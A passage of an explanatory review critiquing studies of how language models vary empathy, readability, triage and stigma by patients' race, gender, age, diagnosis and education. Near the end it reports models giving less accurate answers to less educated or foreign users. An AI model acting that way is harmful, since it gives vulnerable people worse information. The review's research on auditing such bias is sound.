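P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

Ŷ is the model's output, here the empathy score of its reply, and A is the group the writer belongs to. Parity holds if each score is equally likely in both groups. Gabriel and colleagues compared only the groups' average scores, which is a looser test.

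Depending on the prompt, GPT-4's replies scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy for Black writers, and 5% to 17% lower for Asian writers, than for White writers or those of unknown race. Several of these gaps, but not all, were statistically significant. Some versions of the prompt, which the researchers designed as a remedy, reduced or removed the gaps.

The swap and the comparison of real posts can both be right, because they measure different things. In a swap, every group sends the same posts. Demographic parity compares the posts that each group actually wrote, so the gap has two parts:

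gap in average scores = effect of the writer's identity + effect of differences in what the groups wrote

Suppose Black writers in the sample more often asked how to find a therapist, while White writers more often described a crisis. A model that answered requests with advice and crises with comfort would be less warm to Black writers on average, even if it ignored race.

The groups' posts probably did differ. The 26 forums included r/BlackMentalHealth, r/blackladies and r/blackmen, which have their own topics and customs. GPT-4 could also infer race most easily when the writer mentioned it, and people often mention their race because it is part of the problem. Posts by apparently Black writers received an average of 17.3 replies, compared with 5.6 for White writers, which also suggests that they came from different kinds of discussion. Reddit users' replies to Black writers scored lower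 as well, at 0.447 compared with 0.503 for White writers. Human bias or the content of the posts could explain that difference.

The results are also uncertain because the size of a gap between groups can depend heavily on who is sorted into each group. GPT-4's guesses about race matched one researcher's for 94 of 100 posts, but another method, which inferred race from dialect, classed 480 of the 499 posts from r/BlackMentalHealth as written by White people.

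This doesn't show that GPT-4 was fair, because real posts contain many more signs of identity than the 11 rewritten ones, and GPT-4 may have responded to those. A less empathetic reply also affects the Black writer who receives it, whatever its cause. The study shows a disparity in this sample but can't show that race caused it.

Gabriel and colleagues found no significant gap by gender or age among the real posts, but this is weak evidence that no gap exists. The paper does not state the group sizes, but the decimals in its averages are all consistent with whole-number scores from 22 women, 23 men and only 9 writers aged 25 or over. If these inferred sizes are right, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

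### Different questions for each profile

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) is a much larger study of medical questions. It combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups into 84 patient profiles. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, wrote 500 questions per profile about skin, breathing, heart, mental and general health. The same model then answered all 42,000 questions, with a short description of the patient at the start of each prompt.

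As the researchers describe the procedure, the model wrote a new set of questions for every profile, so the groups did not receive the same ones. This is less of a problem than the differing posts on Reddit. The model wrote the questions without access to the patient's profile, so any differences in content between groups should be due to chance and mostly average out over thousands of replies. Reusing one set of 500 questions for all 84 profiles would still have been better, because replies to the same question could then have been compared across profiles.

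The clearest results concern readability. Replies to intersex patients averaged a grade level of 24.6, compared with 22.7 for female patients and 22.5 for male patients. Replies to the two Indigenous groups, American Indian or Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, were also harder to read than most. Two sentiment scores, polarity and subjectivity, were slightly higher for intersex patients, but such scores are a poor guide to empathy. Kondrup and Imouza varied the patient's age but do not report results by age.

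Grade levels this high are suspicious, because grade 22 would be ten years beyond the end of secondary school. At 1.8 syllables a word, the Flesch-Kincaid formula gives grade 22.7 only if sentences average about 44 words. Kondrup and Imouza also report Flesch reading ease, which combines the same two quantities in a different way:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

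Reading ease and grade level are both calculated from the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word, so the two scores together can be used to work out both averages. The replies to female patients had a reading ease of 4.8 and a grade level of 22.7, which imply about 41 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word. For intersex patients, the figures are about 44 words and 1.96 syllables.

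Chatbots rarely write sentences of 41 words, but they often write lists. If list items have no full stops, a readability program may count the whole list as one sentence. The higher reading grade for intersex patients could then reflect longer lists as well as harder language, and repeating a long label such as "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" would raise the score further. This is an inference from the published scores, and confirming it would require checking the replies.

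Kondrup and Imouza also found that the largest gaps were about twice as wide when they grouped patients by both sex and ethnicity as when they used ethnicity alone. This need not contradict the shrinking effects that Malik and colleagues found, because Malik and colleagues averaged the effect of one label over many personas, while Kondrup and Imouza picked out the widest gaps between groups. Seven ethnic groups form 21 pairs, with 6,000 replies in each group. Adding sex makes 21 groups and 210 pairs, with only 2,000 replies in each group. The widest of 210 noisier gaps would usually be larger than the widest of 21, even if sex made no difference.

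### Why the unchanged prompt needs a rerun

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Researchers can't tell how much of a difference between replies comes from the patient's label unless they know how much replies to the same prompt vary. Recent audits of clinical decisions have started to measure this variation.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran each of 16 invented cases through a clinical AI agent ten times without changing the patient details. In one case with signs of a heart attack, the agent recommended intensive care on one run and not on another. Across six kinds of decision, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. For five other models, the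 overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so one model's rate can't serve as the baseline for another.

This baseline shows that some newer models do respond to demographic labels. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models records from a Boston emergency department and asked them to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. They then swapped the patient's gender and first name. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of 9,346 pairs, compared with 0.4% when the researchers repeated a prompt, a gap too large to plausibly be random. The other models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers.

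The direction of the changes varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version, and Gemini 3 Flash did so about 1.3 times as often. Two models showed almost no difference, and the model that changed its answers most often rated the male version as less urgent slightly more often. When the researchers changed only the gender and kept the name, the gap disappeared for Gemini 3 Flash but remained for DeepSeek-V3.1. The main experiment changed name and gender together, so it could not have revealed this difference between the two models.

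Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report an even more striking figure that is much harder to interpret. They added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed their answers in 20.3% of comparisons. They used settings that allow random variation, but don't report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. Some of the descriptions also contradicted the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old White man and then described a 25-year-old woman, which could affect any model's answer. Each model made the same number of comparisons, so the rates for individual models should average 20.3%. They average 36%, so they must measure something else or contain an error.

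Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment found a much smaller effect. In the larger part of the audit, they tested 17 models, some with several settings, on two sets of cases, varying only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer a median of only half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all of them a higher pain rating or more opioids for a Black patient than for a White man.

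The choice of model mattered much more than the patient. Across models, the share of replies that recommended a high dose of opioids for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93%. These audits suggest that current models can respond to demographic labels, but how they respond depends on the model and the task. Young and Matthews required short, structured answers about pain, which may have left less room for bias than a free-form letter would.

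A change rate close to the baseline does not prove fairness either. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, the expected change rate between two patients is

½ × [f(c₀) + f(c)] + δ²

Here f(c₀) and f(c) are the rates at which the model gives different answers when asked twice about the same patient, and δ is the difference between the two patients in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model recommends a specialist for 50% of men and 60% of otherwise identical women. Its repeated answers differ 50% of the time for men and 48% of the time for women, an average of 49%. The ten-point difference is squared, so it adds only one point, which brings the change rate to 50%. An audit that counts only changed answers would almost certainly miss the difference between men and women, so researchers also need to check whether the answers tend to change in the same direction.

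Studies of empathy usually compare average scores. These show which group's replies scored higher, but the studies also need to measure how much scores vary by chance. For example, scores for replies to an unchanged prompt might have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 3. With 30 replies per group, the difference between two groups' averages would then have a standard error of 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 30), or about 0.13. Gaps of up to 0.25 would be common even if the model treated both groups identically. With 1,000 replies per group, the standard error would fall to about 0.02.

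No audit published in 2026 seems to have applied these methods to tone. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) compares the emotional tone of replies by GPT-5 and Claude with that of physicians' replies, but does not compare tone across groups of patients. The evidence on whether empathy depends on the patient therefore comes from older models.

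## Diagnosis and age in the ETH Zurich experiment

The most direct evidence on diagnosis and age comes from Yao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o ("GPT" below) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ("Claude") write messages telling invented patients their diagnoses. The same two models then scored every message for empathy.

### The prompts and the patients

Every prompt follows one template, in which the model plays a physician talking to a patient who has recently had medical tests. The prompt gives the patient's age, geographical group, gender, education, diagnosis and outlook, followed by an instruction to output only a short speech to the patient. In one version, the patient is a 70-year-old Asian woman with a university degree who is about to learn that she has Alzheimer's disease. Yao and colleagues wanted to avoid emotional framing, so the template includes no request for kindness or mention of the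 patient's feelings.

The diagnoses, ages and outlooks form ten scenarios:

| Diagnosis | Patient's age | Outlook stated in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 8, 12, 30 or 60 | Chronic, but manageable with lifestyle changes and medical support |
| Pancreatic cancer | 50 | About 13% survive five years, despite treatment |
| Pancreatic cancer | 75 | About 8% survive five years at advanced stages; the focus is on palliative care |
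| Chronic ischemic heart disease (poor blood supply to the heart) | 50 or 80 | Manageable with drugs, lifestyle changes and possibly a procedure to restore blood flow, though advanced age adds risk |
| Alzheimer's disease | 70 or 85 | No cure; supportive and palliative care |

The researchers combined these scenarios with three geographical groups (European, African and Asian), two genders and three levels of education (high school diploma or lower, university degree, medical degree). Each of the eight adult scenarios gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 prompts. Children could have only the lowest level of education, so each of their two scenarios gives 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 8 × 18 + 2 × 6 = 156 prompts.

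Each model answered each prompt once, which produced 312 speeches but no measure of how much replies to the same prompt vary.

### Rubrics and text-and-rater pairs

GPT and Claude each scored all 312 speeches from 1 to 3, separately for affective and cognitive empathy. A speech's affective score is 1 if it shows little or no emotional resonance, 2 if it acknowledges the person's feelings but only partly shares or validates them, and 3 if it fully shares and validates them. Its cognitive score is 1 if it misses the person's perspective or offers only facts and generic advice, and 3 if it reflects their situation with insight and precision.

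Both rubrics call the person receiving empathy "the speaker", but the patients in this experiment never say anything. The judge has to infer their feelings from the diagnosis and outlook in the original prompt. It might expect more comfort for a patient with cancer than for one with obesity, so some of the differences between diagnoses could come from the judge's expectations rather than the speeches.

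Claude and GPT each rated both their own text and the other's, which gives four pairs of writer and rater. Yao and colleagues analysed each pair separately. A difference that appears in all four is less likely to be a quirk of one writer or one rater.

To test whether scores differed between diagnoses or age groups, they used an F test, which calculates a ratio:

F = variation between the groups' averages ÷ variation within the groups

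Both quantities are adjusted for the number of groups and speeches. If the groups differ only by chance, F is usually near 1. With four groups and 156 speeches, chance alone would give an F above about 2.7 only one time in 20.

Running 20 such tests on data with no real differences should still produce about one false alarm. Yao and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With 20 tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the second smallest by 10, and so on. On average, no more than about 5% of the results that remain below 0.05 should be false alarms.

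### Differences between diagnoses

Affective empathy differed significantly between diagnoses in all four pairs:

| Text and rater | F | Corrected p | Highest average | Lowest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's text, rated by GPT | 14.28 | below 0.001 | Alzheimer's, 2.61 | Heart disease, 1.94 |
| Claude's text, rated by Claude | 14.06 | below 0.001 | Pancreatic cancer, 2.31 | Heart disease, 1.64 |
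| GPT's text, rated by GPT | 21.81 | below 0.001 | Alzheimer's, 2.97 | Heart disease, 2.28 |
| GPT's text, rated by Claude | 3.57 | 0.035 | Alzheimer's, about 2.5 | Obesity, about 2.2 |

(The paper gives no averages for the last pair. These two follow from its other tables, which report how far each rater's scores for the two models' texts differed for each diagnosis.)

Judging by the F values, diagnosis has a large effect in the first three pairs, where it accounts for 22%, 22% and 30% of the variation in scores, and a modest effect in the fourth, where it accounts for 7%. Yao and colleagues describe the difference between Alzheimer's and heart disease as nearly one scale point, but the largest gap within any single pair is 0.69.

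The ranking of the diagnoses also changes. Alzheimer's comes first in three of the four pairs and pancreatic cancer in the other, but this switch means little because Claude scored the two diagnoses within about 0.06 of each other in both models' texts. The change at the bottom is larger. Claude gave its own speeches about heart disease an average of 1.64 but gave GPT's 2.25, slightly more than it gave GPT's speeches about obesity. Overall, speeches about the two incurable or usually fatal diseases tended to score higher than speeches about the two manageable ones, but the results don't show that models in general write the least empathetic speeches for heart patients.

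### Differences between ages

The age results depend much more on the rater. GPT rated speeches to patients under 18 and patients aged 65 or over 0.26 higher for affective empathy than speeches to patients aged 18 to 64. This U-shaped pattern was the same size and significant in both Claude's text (corrected p = 0.004) and GPT's (corrected p = 0.002).

With Claude as the rater, the difference was 0.03 for Claude's text and 0.17 for GPT's, and neither was significant. Yao and colleagues conclude that the age pattern is specific to how GPT rates. This is reasonable for Claude's text, but less convincing for GPT's. The 0.17 difference is in the same direction as the 0.26 difference, and with this many speeches each estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.17 either way, so Claude's ratings may contain a weaker version of the same pattern.

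### Why an age pattern could be a diagnosis pattern

The four age groups contain very different diagnoses:

| Age group | Obesity | Pancreatic cancer | Heart disease | Alzheimer's | Total prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 18–49 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 50–64 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 54 |
| 65 and over | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 72 |

Every patient under 50 has obesity, and every patient with Alzheimer's is over 65. Patients with Alzheimer's make up half of the oldest group and tend to get warm speeches, so the oldest group's speeches would score well for empathy even if the models ignored age.

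The published averages allow a rough check of how much this matters. Suppose that age has no effect at all, so speeches to patients with the same diagnosis have the same average score at every age. The mix of diagnoses would still produce a gap between the youngest and oldest groups together and the two groups in between:

| Text and rater | Reported gap | Gap expected from the mix of diagnoses alone |
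| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's text, rated by GPT | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| GPT's text, rated by GPT | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Claude's text, rated by Claude | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| GPT's text, rated by Claude | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.14 |

(The expected gaps are ranges because some of the diagnosis averages can be worked out only approximately.)

The mix of diagnoses could explain most of the 0.17 gap in the last pair, but only part of the 0.26 gap in GPT's ratings. Speeches to children could account for the rest. If GPT gave every speech to a child the maximum score of 3, the expected gap in its two pairs would rise to between 0.15 and 0.32, even if age made no difference among adults.

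Education could also explain any warmth in the speeches to children, rather than age, because every child in the study has the lowest level of education and less educated patients generally got warmer speeches. Comparing children with 30-year-olds removes the difference in diagnosis, because obesity is the only diagnosis in both groups, but it doesn't remove the difference in education.

The same problem affects the diagnosis results, since Alzheimer's speeches could score highly partly because the patients are 70 or 85. But age can't explain why pancreatic cancer speeches scored higher than heart disease speeches. The cancer patients are 50 or 75, the heart patients are 50 or 80, and both groups have the same mix of education, gender and geography. The gap was about 0.2 or more in every pair, and 0.67 when Claude rated its own text. This is the study's best evidence that the diagnosis itself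 matters.

### Comparisons that would separate age from diagnosis

An age effect would be more convincing if it appeared among patients with the same diagnosis. The best comparisons are between patients aged 30 and 60 with obesity, and between patients aged 50 and 80 with heart disease. Within each pair, the two ages have the same stated outlook, the same mix of education levels and 18 prompts each. For children, the fairest comparison is with the 12 prompts for adults who have obesity and the lowest level of education.

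The other two diagnoses are less useful. Pancreatic cancer has a worse outlook at 75 than at 50, so age isn't the only thing that changes. Both Alzheimer's patients are in the oldest group, so comparing them can't test the U shape.

Yao and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could make these comparisons now, but 18 speeches at each age are too few to detect a modest effect. Scores within a pair have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so only a gap larger than about 0.33 would reliably stand out from chance. Sending each prompt ten or twenty times would be a cheap way to detect smaller gaps.

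The researchers acknowledge that age and diagnosis go together in their design, but say they kept combinations that occur in real populations and did not aim to infer causes. That is a fair reason to leave out children with Alzheimer's, but they could have avoided some of the confounding and kept the combinations realistic. For example, obesity is common at 75, and including 75-year-olds with obesity would have shown whether older patients get warmer speeches when they don't have a fatal or incurable disease. The sample is also unrealistic in other ways, since a third of the adults have a medical degree.

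The summary on Yao and colleagues' project page is also worded less cautiously than the paper, because it describes diagnosis as the "primary driver" of affective empathy. The experiment can show that diagnosis was more consistently associated with the scores than age was, but its design can't support ranking them as causes.

### The outlook changes with the diagnosis

The prompt also includes a prognosis that depends on the patient's diagnosis. It states that about 13% of 50-year-olds with pancreatic cancer survive five years, but describes heart disease at the same age as "manageable". A physician would probably speak more gently to the patient with the worse prognosis, whatever the disease was called. A low chance of survival is upsetting information even if the template contains no emotional language.

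The results therefore can't show whether the models responded to the name of the disease or to the seriousness of the outlook. Researchers could test this by leaving out the outlook, or by giving the same diagnosis once with a good outlook and once with a bad one. If the warmth changed with the outlook, the models would be responding to how bad the news was. If speeches about heart disease were still less warm when the outlook was poor, the models would be treating the disease itself differently.

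There is some independent evidence that models respond strongly to emotional content. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* used a program that labels the emotions in a text to compare replies across two datasets. On the dataset of naturally emotional accounts by patients, "caring" was the dominant emotion in 92% of GPT-5's replies and 82% of Claude's, although the prompts had not asked for empathy. On the other dataset, which is closer to formal medical explanation, the share reached only 53% for one model and 41% for another, even when the prompts asked for empathy. The ETH Zurich prompts contain no words from the patient, so the diagnosis and outlook provide nearly all the emotional content.

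### Why cognitive empathy could hardly vary

Yao and colleagues describe cognitive empathy as stable, but the ceiling effect limited how much it could vary. Every group averaged about 2.8 or more out of 3, so no two groups could differ by more than about 0.2.

GPT never gave a cognitive score below 2 and averaged 2.85, so it must have given the maximum of 3 to about 85% of the speeches. Claude used the whole scale but averaged 2.81.

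The task made high scores easy to get. The prompt gives the model the patient's age, diagnosis and outlook, so the model can reflect the situation accurately mostly by repeating the prompt. The patient also says nothing the model could misunderstand. A patient who asked an ambiguous question, or hid a worry behind a practical question, would be a harder test of understanding.

A second test in the paper shows how much the scores depend on the rubric. Yao and colleagues also scored the speeches with EmotionQueen, a benchmark that rates four empathy skills from 1 to 3, using GPT-4o as the judge. Both models averaged only about 1.1 for recognising unstated emotions, near the bottom of the scale instead of the top, although most readers would consider this skill part of cognitive empathy. The researchers treat this as a serious deficit in the models, but an equally good explanation may be that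 the patient wrote no message in which to find an unstated emotion.

The ceiling also applies to one affective result. GPT's ratings of its own speeches about Alzheimer's averaged 2.97, which means that 35 of the 36 got a 3. The true difference from heart disease in that pair could therefore be larger than 0.69.

### Stigma towards addiction, mental illness and obesity

Most other research on how models treat different diagnoses measures stigma instead of warmth. The two are related, but a reply can comfort a patient and still stigmatize him by calling him an addict.

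Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 prompts about alcohol use, drug use and alcohol-related liver disease. Physicians found stigmatizing language in 35.4% of the answers. Instructions designed to prevent it reduced the share to 6.3%. Longer answers were more likely to contain such language, perhaps because they had more words, so a comparison between diagnoses would need to account for length.

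That study had no other diagnosis for comparison. A review, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, cites work that did compare conditions and found that models often use person-first language, such as "a person with depression", for depression and anxiety, but much less reliably for addiction. The review also notes that models are more likely to use labels such as "alcoholic" when the user has written them first.

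*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) compared mental illnesses directly. The researchers gave GPT-4o and four Llama models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asked questions from a US survey on stigma, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatizing answer 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for alcohol dependence, compared with 75% and 79% for the largest Llama model. All but the smallest Llama 3.1 model showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and no model showed any towards people with daily troubles.

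These answers concern a third person, and Moore and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict behaviour. In a second experiment, they sent the models messages from people with different symptoms and checked whether the replies were clinically appropriate. Nearly all replies to signs of mania were appropriate, as were about 80% of replies to suicidal thoughts. For GPT-4o, about 45% of replies to delusions were appropriate. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time overall. Each symptom had only two test messages, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

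One of these messages also shows that a warm reply isn't always a good one. When a person said they knew they were dead, every model invited them to say more, but none told them they were alive. Such a reply could score high on an empathy rubric that rewards sharing and validating feelings.

In the survey by Moore and colleagues, larger and newer models showed about as much stigma as smaller and older ones. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, extended the survey to eight conditions and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to write out its reasoning and used a model to tag stigmatizing statements in it. The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatizing answers, but their reasoning showed no similar improvement. Reasoning about eating disorders, bipolar disorder, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia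 tended to receive the most tags, with fewer for borderline personality disorder and psychosis. In one example, a model would accept a woman with depression into the family because her illness was treatable, which implies that an untreatable illness would be a reason to refuse.

The kind of stigma also varied with the diagnosis. For schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, the models often assumed that the person was dangerous. For eating disorders and bipolar disorder, they more often treated possibly normal behaviour as a symptom.

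Even when the description was of ordinary daily troubles, three of the four models that Sankar and colleagues discuss in detail each received between 40 and 58 tags for 42 answers, mostly for treating normal worries as signs of illness. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, received only 18, but it was also the judge. Its tags matched human annotations well on a sample of 100 passages, with an F1 score of 93.3% (a measure that combines missed and false tags). Still, a result in which the judge performs best needs confirmation from another judge. Readers of a chatbot's reply may also never see the reasoning, so these counts don't show that the replies themselves were cold.

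The newer evidence on obesity is more favourable, but narrow. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, about a 10-year-old's risk of developing obesity. None of the 126 replies to questions that left out the child's background contained stigmatizing or harmful language. But the researchers scored this only as pass or fail, and the child had not been diagnosed with obesity. Models that reply politely can still make different assumptions about patients. When asked to compare two otherwise identical children, these models assigned the higher risk to the one from a low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions.

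A hospital's medical records may already contain judgemental wording. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) gave models two versions of a clinical note about a man with knee pain and a body mass index of 40. In the stigmatizing version, he "claims" that his symptoms persist and "insists" that he has done his exercises. The study reports that such language skews the models' decisions. It did not measure the warmth of messages to the patient, but a tool that drafts messages from the record would also have this wording in its input.

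### Other evidence on age

There is less evidence on age alone, and little of it concerns messages to patients. Cheng and Vinge (2025), in *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers*, asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with 16 statements about older patients. It averaged 4.2 out of 5 on the positive statements, higher than medical students, emergency medicine residents and neurologists in earlier studies. This is consistent with the warm speeches to older patients in the ETH Zurich study, but agreeing that most old people are pleasant is very different from writing to an older patient about dementia. Developers also train models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so a questionnaire may be an easy test.

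Age is simple to vary without changing anything else. Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, asked GPT-4o to describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, in otherwise identical prompts. The same method would work for a diagnosis that occurs at most ages, such as asthma or type 1 diabetes.

When researchers have varied the age of the person a message addresses, the effect has depended on the model. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), models wrote persuasive messages on subjects such as climate policy for different age groups. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were most directive towards people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral Large 2.1 towards older people.

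## Education and gender

In the ETH Zurich experiment, education and gender are much easier to separate from diagnosis than age is, because each adult scenario appears equally often at every level of education, and each scenario appears equally often with every gender. Yao and colleagues found less affective empathy towards patients with more education, and no significant difference between men and women.

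### Cooler speeches to patients with a medical degree

Yao and colleagues compared patients with at most a high school diploma to patients with a medical degree. A positive gap means the less educated patients got warmer speeches.

| Text and rater | Gap in affective empathy | Corrected p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's text, rated by GPT | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Claude's text, rated by Claude | 0.46 | below 0.001 |
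| GPT's text, rated by GPT | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| GPT's text, rated by Claude | 0.08 | 0.600 |

Both raters found a gap of about half a point in Claude's text. On a three-point scale, that is equivalent to half of the speeches to patients with a medical degree scoring one level lower.

GPT's ratings of its own speeches show a clear empathy gap between the two groups, while Claude's ratings of the same speeches show almost none (0.08). The 95% confidence interval for Claude's figure runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so a modest gap remains possible.

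Claude 3.7 wrote less warmly to patients with a medical degree, whether the ratings came from Claude 3.7 or GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, only its ratings of its own text show the same pattern. Yao and colleagues write that models do this "consistently", but Claude 3.7's ratings of GPT-4o's text don't support that. Their human ratings can't settle the matter, because the four annotators read only speeches to patients with the lowest level of education.

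The published figures suggest that Claude's speeches become less empathetic with education even among patients without a medical degree, so the result might not be limited to doctors, whom a model might address as colleagues. When Claude was the rater, the two models' speeches to the least educated patients scored within 0.03 of each other. GPT's speeches scored 0.38 higher than Claude's for university graduates and 0.42 higher for patients with a medical degree. Claude gave GPT's speeches similar scores at the lowest and highest levels of education, so most of the drop in empathy in Claude's speeches seems to come between high school and university.

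### The children in the lowest education group

The lowest education group contains 60 prompts, 12 of them for children with obesity. The other two groups contain 48 prompts each, all for adults. If the models wrote especially warmly to children, age would explain part of the gap between education groups.

The published averages limit how much this could matter. Children make up a fifth of the group. If every speech to a child received the maximum score of 3, leaving the children out would lower a group average of m by (3 − m) ÷ 4, or about 0.13 for an average of 2.5.

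| Text and rater | Reported gap | Smallest possible gap among adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's text, rated by GPT | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Claude's text, rated by Claude | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| GPT's text, rated by GPT | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT's text, rated by Claude | 0.08 | −0.08 |

(The paper doesn't give the group averages as numbers. These limits follow from the overall averages and from its statement that university graduates fall between the other two groups.)

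Children can't account for the whole gap in the first three pairs, but they could account for a good part of it when Claude rated its own text. They could also account for some of the drop between high school and university.

The released data already allow an adults-only comparison, which would give an actual result instead of these limits. Each of the 48 adult prompts at the lowest education level has a matching prompt that differs only in giving the patient a medical degree. Comparing the speeches within each pair would exclude the children and remove the variation between diagnoses.

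### Reading level and warmth

Both models also wrote text that was harder to read for more educated patients, and the difference was larger for Claude. The table shows the rise in Flesch-Kincaid grade alongside the fall in warmth.

| | Claude's text | GPT's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade, high school diploma or lower | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Grade, medical degree | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Rise in grade | 5.3 | 2.9 |
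| Fall in affective empathy, rated by GPT | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fall in affective empathy, rated by Claude | 0.46 | 0.08 |

A rise of 5.3 grades is large. If the words stayed the same length, the sentences would have to become about 14 words longer.

US health bodies, including the National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association, advise writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade level. Neither model's messages met this level on average, even for the least educated group. Messages to adults in that group were probably harder to read than the group's average, because the models wrote their easiest text for children. Text at a grade 12 level is unlikely to be a problem for a patient with a medical degree.

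Yao and colleagues suggest that models use a more formal and less emotional style with technically trained patients. In the table, the model that raised its reading level more also lost more warmth, which fits that explanation. The prompt's request for a short speech may explain why, because every sentence about blood flow or treatment options leaves less room for comfort. But a comparison of two models can't show that harder language makes a speech less warm, and the results for heart disease point the other way. Both models wrote their easiest text about heart disease, yet those speeches had the lowest affective scores in three of the four pairs.

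Technical language can also be warm. A physician could tell a colleague, "The angiogram shows severe stenosis, and I'm so sorry, because you know better than most what that means." To test whether the two changes are linked, researchers could hold the reading level fixed while varying the patient's education. If the gap in warmth disappeared, the difference in reading level would explain it. Otherwise, the gap would have another cause.

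In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025), patients at an emergency eye clinic rated a clinician's discharge text 0.33 points higher for empathy, on a five-point scale, than one by GPT-5. This difference did not vary meaningfully with the patients' education or sex.

### Explanations by newer models for different readers

The closest test of newer models comes from orthodontics. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication*, Allaf, Özcan and Özuğur (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 to explain three bite problems in Turkish. Each prompt described the reader as a healthcare worker, an engineer or an adult with no technical education. Three orthodontists scored the 135 explanations from 1 to 5 on terminology, clarity, accuracy, empathy and how clearly they set out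 the next steps.

The average of these five scores was 3.28 for the adult with no technical education, 3.22 for the healthcare worker and 2.85 for the engineer. The engineer's explanations scored significantly lower than either of the others. Allaf and colleagues suggest that models are practised at writing simply for lay people and technically for clinicians, and that an engineer falls between these two audiences.

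If a reader's medical knowledge alone made models less empathetic, the explanations written for the healthcare worker might have scored lowest. But the study reports only a combined score for each reader, so the empathy scores could have followed a different pattern. Empathy was among the models' strongest areas overall.

The scoring also has a weakness, because the orthodontists had to judge whether the terminology suited the intended reader, but the researchers hid the reader's identity from them. Unless the text gave it away, the raters had to guess. Allaf and colleagues also replaced one rater whose scores were unrelated to the others', but the engineer's explanations still scored lowest when they put that rater's scores back.

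The orthodontic study found a correlation of only 0.06 between a Turkish readability score and the orthodontists' ratings of clarity, which is another reason not to treat readability as a measure of good communication.

### Condescension towards less educated users

In the ETH Zurich study, patients with less education got warmer speeches. Other research suggests less educated people can also get worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. About 1,000 of the questions came from science exams, and the rest tested common misconceptions. One user was a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'".

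On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than when the prompt contained no biography. The biographies also differed in dialect, hobbies and much else, so the researchers ran a second test in which each pair used similar language and differed only in education. The results on science questions were much less uniform:

| Correct answers | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
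| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| US user, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| US user, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian user, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian user, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

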